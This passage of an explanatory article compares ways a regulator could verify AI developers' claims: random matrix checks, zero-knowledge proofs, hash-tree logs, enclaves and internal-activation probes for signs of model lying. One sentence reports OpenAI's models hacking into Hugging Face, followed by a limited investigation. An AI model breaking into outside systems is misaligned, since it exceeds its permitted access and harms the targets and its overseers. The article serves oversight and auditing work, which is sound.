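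Such a check can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the result with about three million. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it through the original tables and through the claimed result, and compares the two. One check misses a wrong result at most half the time, and 20 checks in a row all miss it less than once in a million times. Modern proof systems use related random checks and add other random values to hide the weights.

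The difficulty is the computation needed to produce the proof. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a 500-question benchmark would take about five days on one machine. Newer systems may be faster, but in April 2026 Bicakci still considered the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, which are many times smaller than the largest models.

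The developer also has to see the questions, because it runs the model and calculates the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore unsuitable for secret tests, which enclaves are designed to allow. Bicakci describes existing methods for calculating on encrypted questions as several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models.

Even an instant proof would show only that the developer did the calculation correctly. Suppose a developer proves that its model refused 495 of 500 dangerous requests. The proof would be just as valid if the developer had picked requests so crude that any model would refuse them, or if it had committed to a cautious model that it doesn't sell. The authority should therefore choose the requests itself, after the developer has committed to a model, and find out separately which model customers use.

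### One short code for a million log entries

Commitments are useful even without any proof about a model's behaviour. Suppose a developer keeps a log of one million entries recording who accessed its model weights. The authority doesn't want to store the log, but wants to be able to check later whether anyone has changed an entry. The developer can give the authority a 32-byte code, calculated from the log using a structure called a hash tree.

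With only four entries, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, then does the same with C and D. Finally, it joins the two combined hashes and hashes them into one, called the root, which it gives to the authority. If the authority later asks for entry C, the developer supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The authority hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes the pair, then joins that to the combined hash of A and B and hashes again. If the result matches the root it received, C is unchanged. Finding a different entry that leads to the same root is practically impossible with a sound hash function.

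Each round of pairing halves the number of codes, so a million entries need 20 rounds to reach one root. To prove that one entry is unchanged, the developer therefore supplies the entry and 20 other codes, which total 640 bytes. Doubling the log to two million entries would add only one more code.

Short or predictable entries need extra protection. One of the 20 codes is the hash of a neighbouring entry, which the authority hasn't asked to see. If that entry can only be "access approved" or "access refused", anyone with the code can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Thieves could use the same method to recover Social Security numbers from the codes in the SEC's audit trail. To prevent such guessing, the developer adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it and reveals the number only when it discloses the entry. A million random numbers of 32 bytes take up 32 megabytes.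 The developer has to keep them safe, because without an entry's number it can't prove that the entry is unchanged.

The authority can also check entries at random. If the developer had altered 1% of the log, a sample of 300 entries would include at least one altered entry about 95% of the time. If it had altered only ten of the million entries, the chance would be about 0.3%. Inspectors looking for one deleted name should therefore ask for the entries from the relevant night.

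A hash tree can't show that the log was accurate when the developer made it. An employee could copy the weights while logging was off, or write a false entry before the developer calculated the root, and every later check would still succeed. Frequent commitments leave less time to falsify the log. If the developer sent a new root every hour, an employee would have at most an hour to do so, and the roots would total 768 bytes a day. The authority could also compare the entries with records that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud supplier's bills.

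The method has an unusual advantage for a regulator worried about theft, because the root contains nothing worth stealing. The regulator could even publish the root, which would stop an intruder from secretly replacing it.

### What each method leaves with the regulator

The table compares the methods from the authority's point of view. The maturity column covers only their use in auditing AI models, since hash trees and enclaves have long had other uses.

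| Method | What the regulator learns | What it stores | Whom it must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through an ordinary account | The model's answers | Questions and answers | The developer, to answer with the real model and not to study the questions | Routine |
| Selected numbers from inside the model | Answers and signs of manipulation or lying | A few megabytes of numbers | The developer, to take them from the right model | Laboratory results; weak on new kinds of lies |
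| Enclave | A test result, and sometimes the replies | The result, the attestation and any replies | The chip maker, whoever controls the machine, and the authors of any code it can't inspect | Trials with one small commercial model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a stated calculation is correct | The commitment and the proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Slow even for medium-sized models |
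| Hash tree | Whether a disclosed entry has changed | 32 bytes, plus any entries it asks for | The developer, to have recorded the truth | Simple enough to use now |

An authority could combine commitments and enclaves by having the developer commit to its model before an audit, running the secret test in an enclave, and checking that the attested model matches the commitment. If someone later broke that type of enclave, the commitment would still identify the model that the developer had declared, but the test result could no longer be trusted.

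### What the laboratory tests leave out

In every trial, the developer wanted the test to succeed. In the Gemini design, the side that hosts the enclave can switch it off at any time, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only stop the system from working. An uncooperative developer could use either weakness to delay a test, or spend weeks disputing the auditor's code before approving it. The authority could avoid the first kind of delay by renting the machine itself, but it would need legal deadlines to limit disputes over the code.

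The methods also work only if the authority knows which model to ask about. An unreleased model that a developer uses only internally has no customers who could compare its hash with that of the audited model. An inspector might hear about it from an employee or find it in a budget, and then use an enclave to test it.

Much of an investigation doesn't involve running a model. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal and colleagues report that the two sides had agreed in advance on seven questions, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. An enclave might have let the researchers query that model, but it wouldn't have widened the investigation beyond the seven questions or limited what OpenAI could redact.

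Documents and interviews are harder still. A hash can show that nobody has changed a memo since the developer committed to it, but not that the memo is complete or that its author believed it. In principle, a program in an enclave could search a developer's internal messages and release only the relevant ones, but the trials with the British institute and Google tested models and didn't attempt this. An inspector would still have to interview the people involved to find out why a manager overruled a warning.
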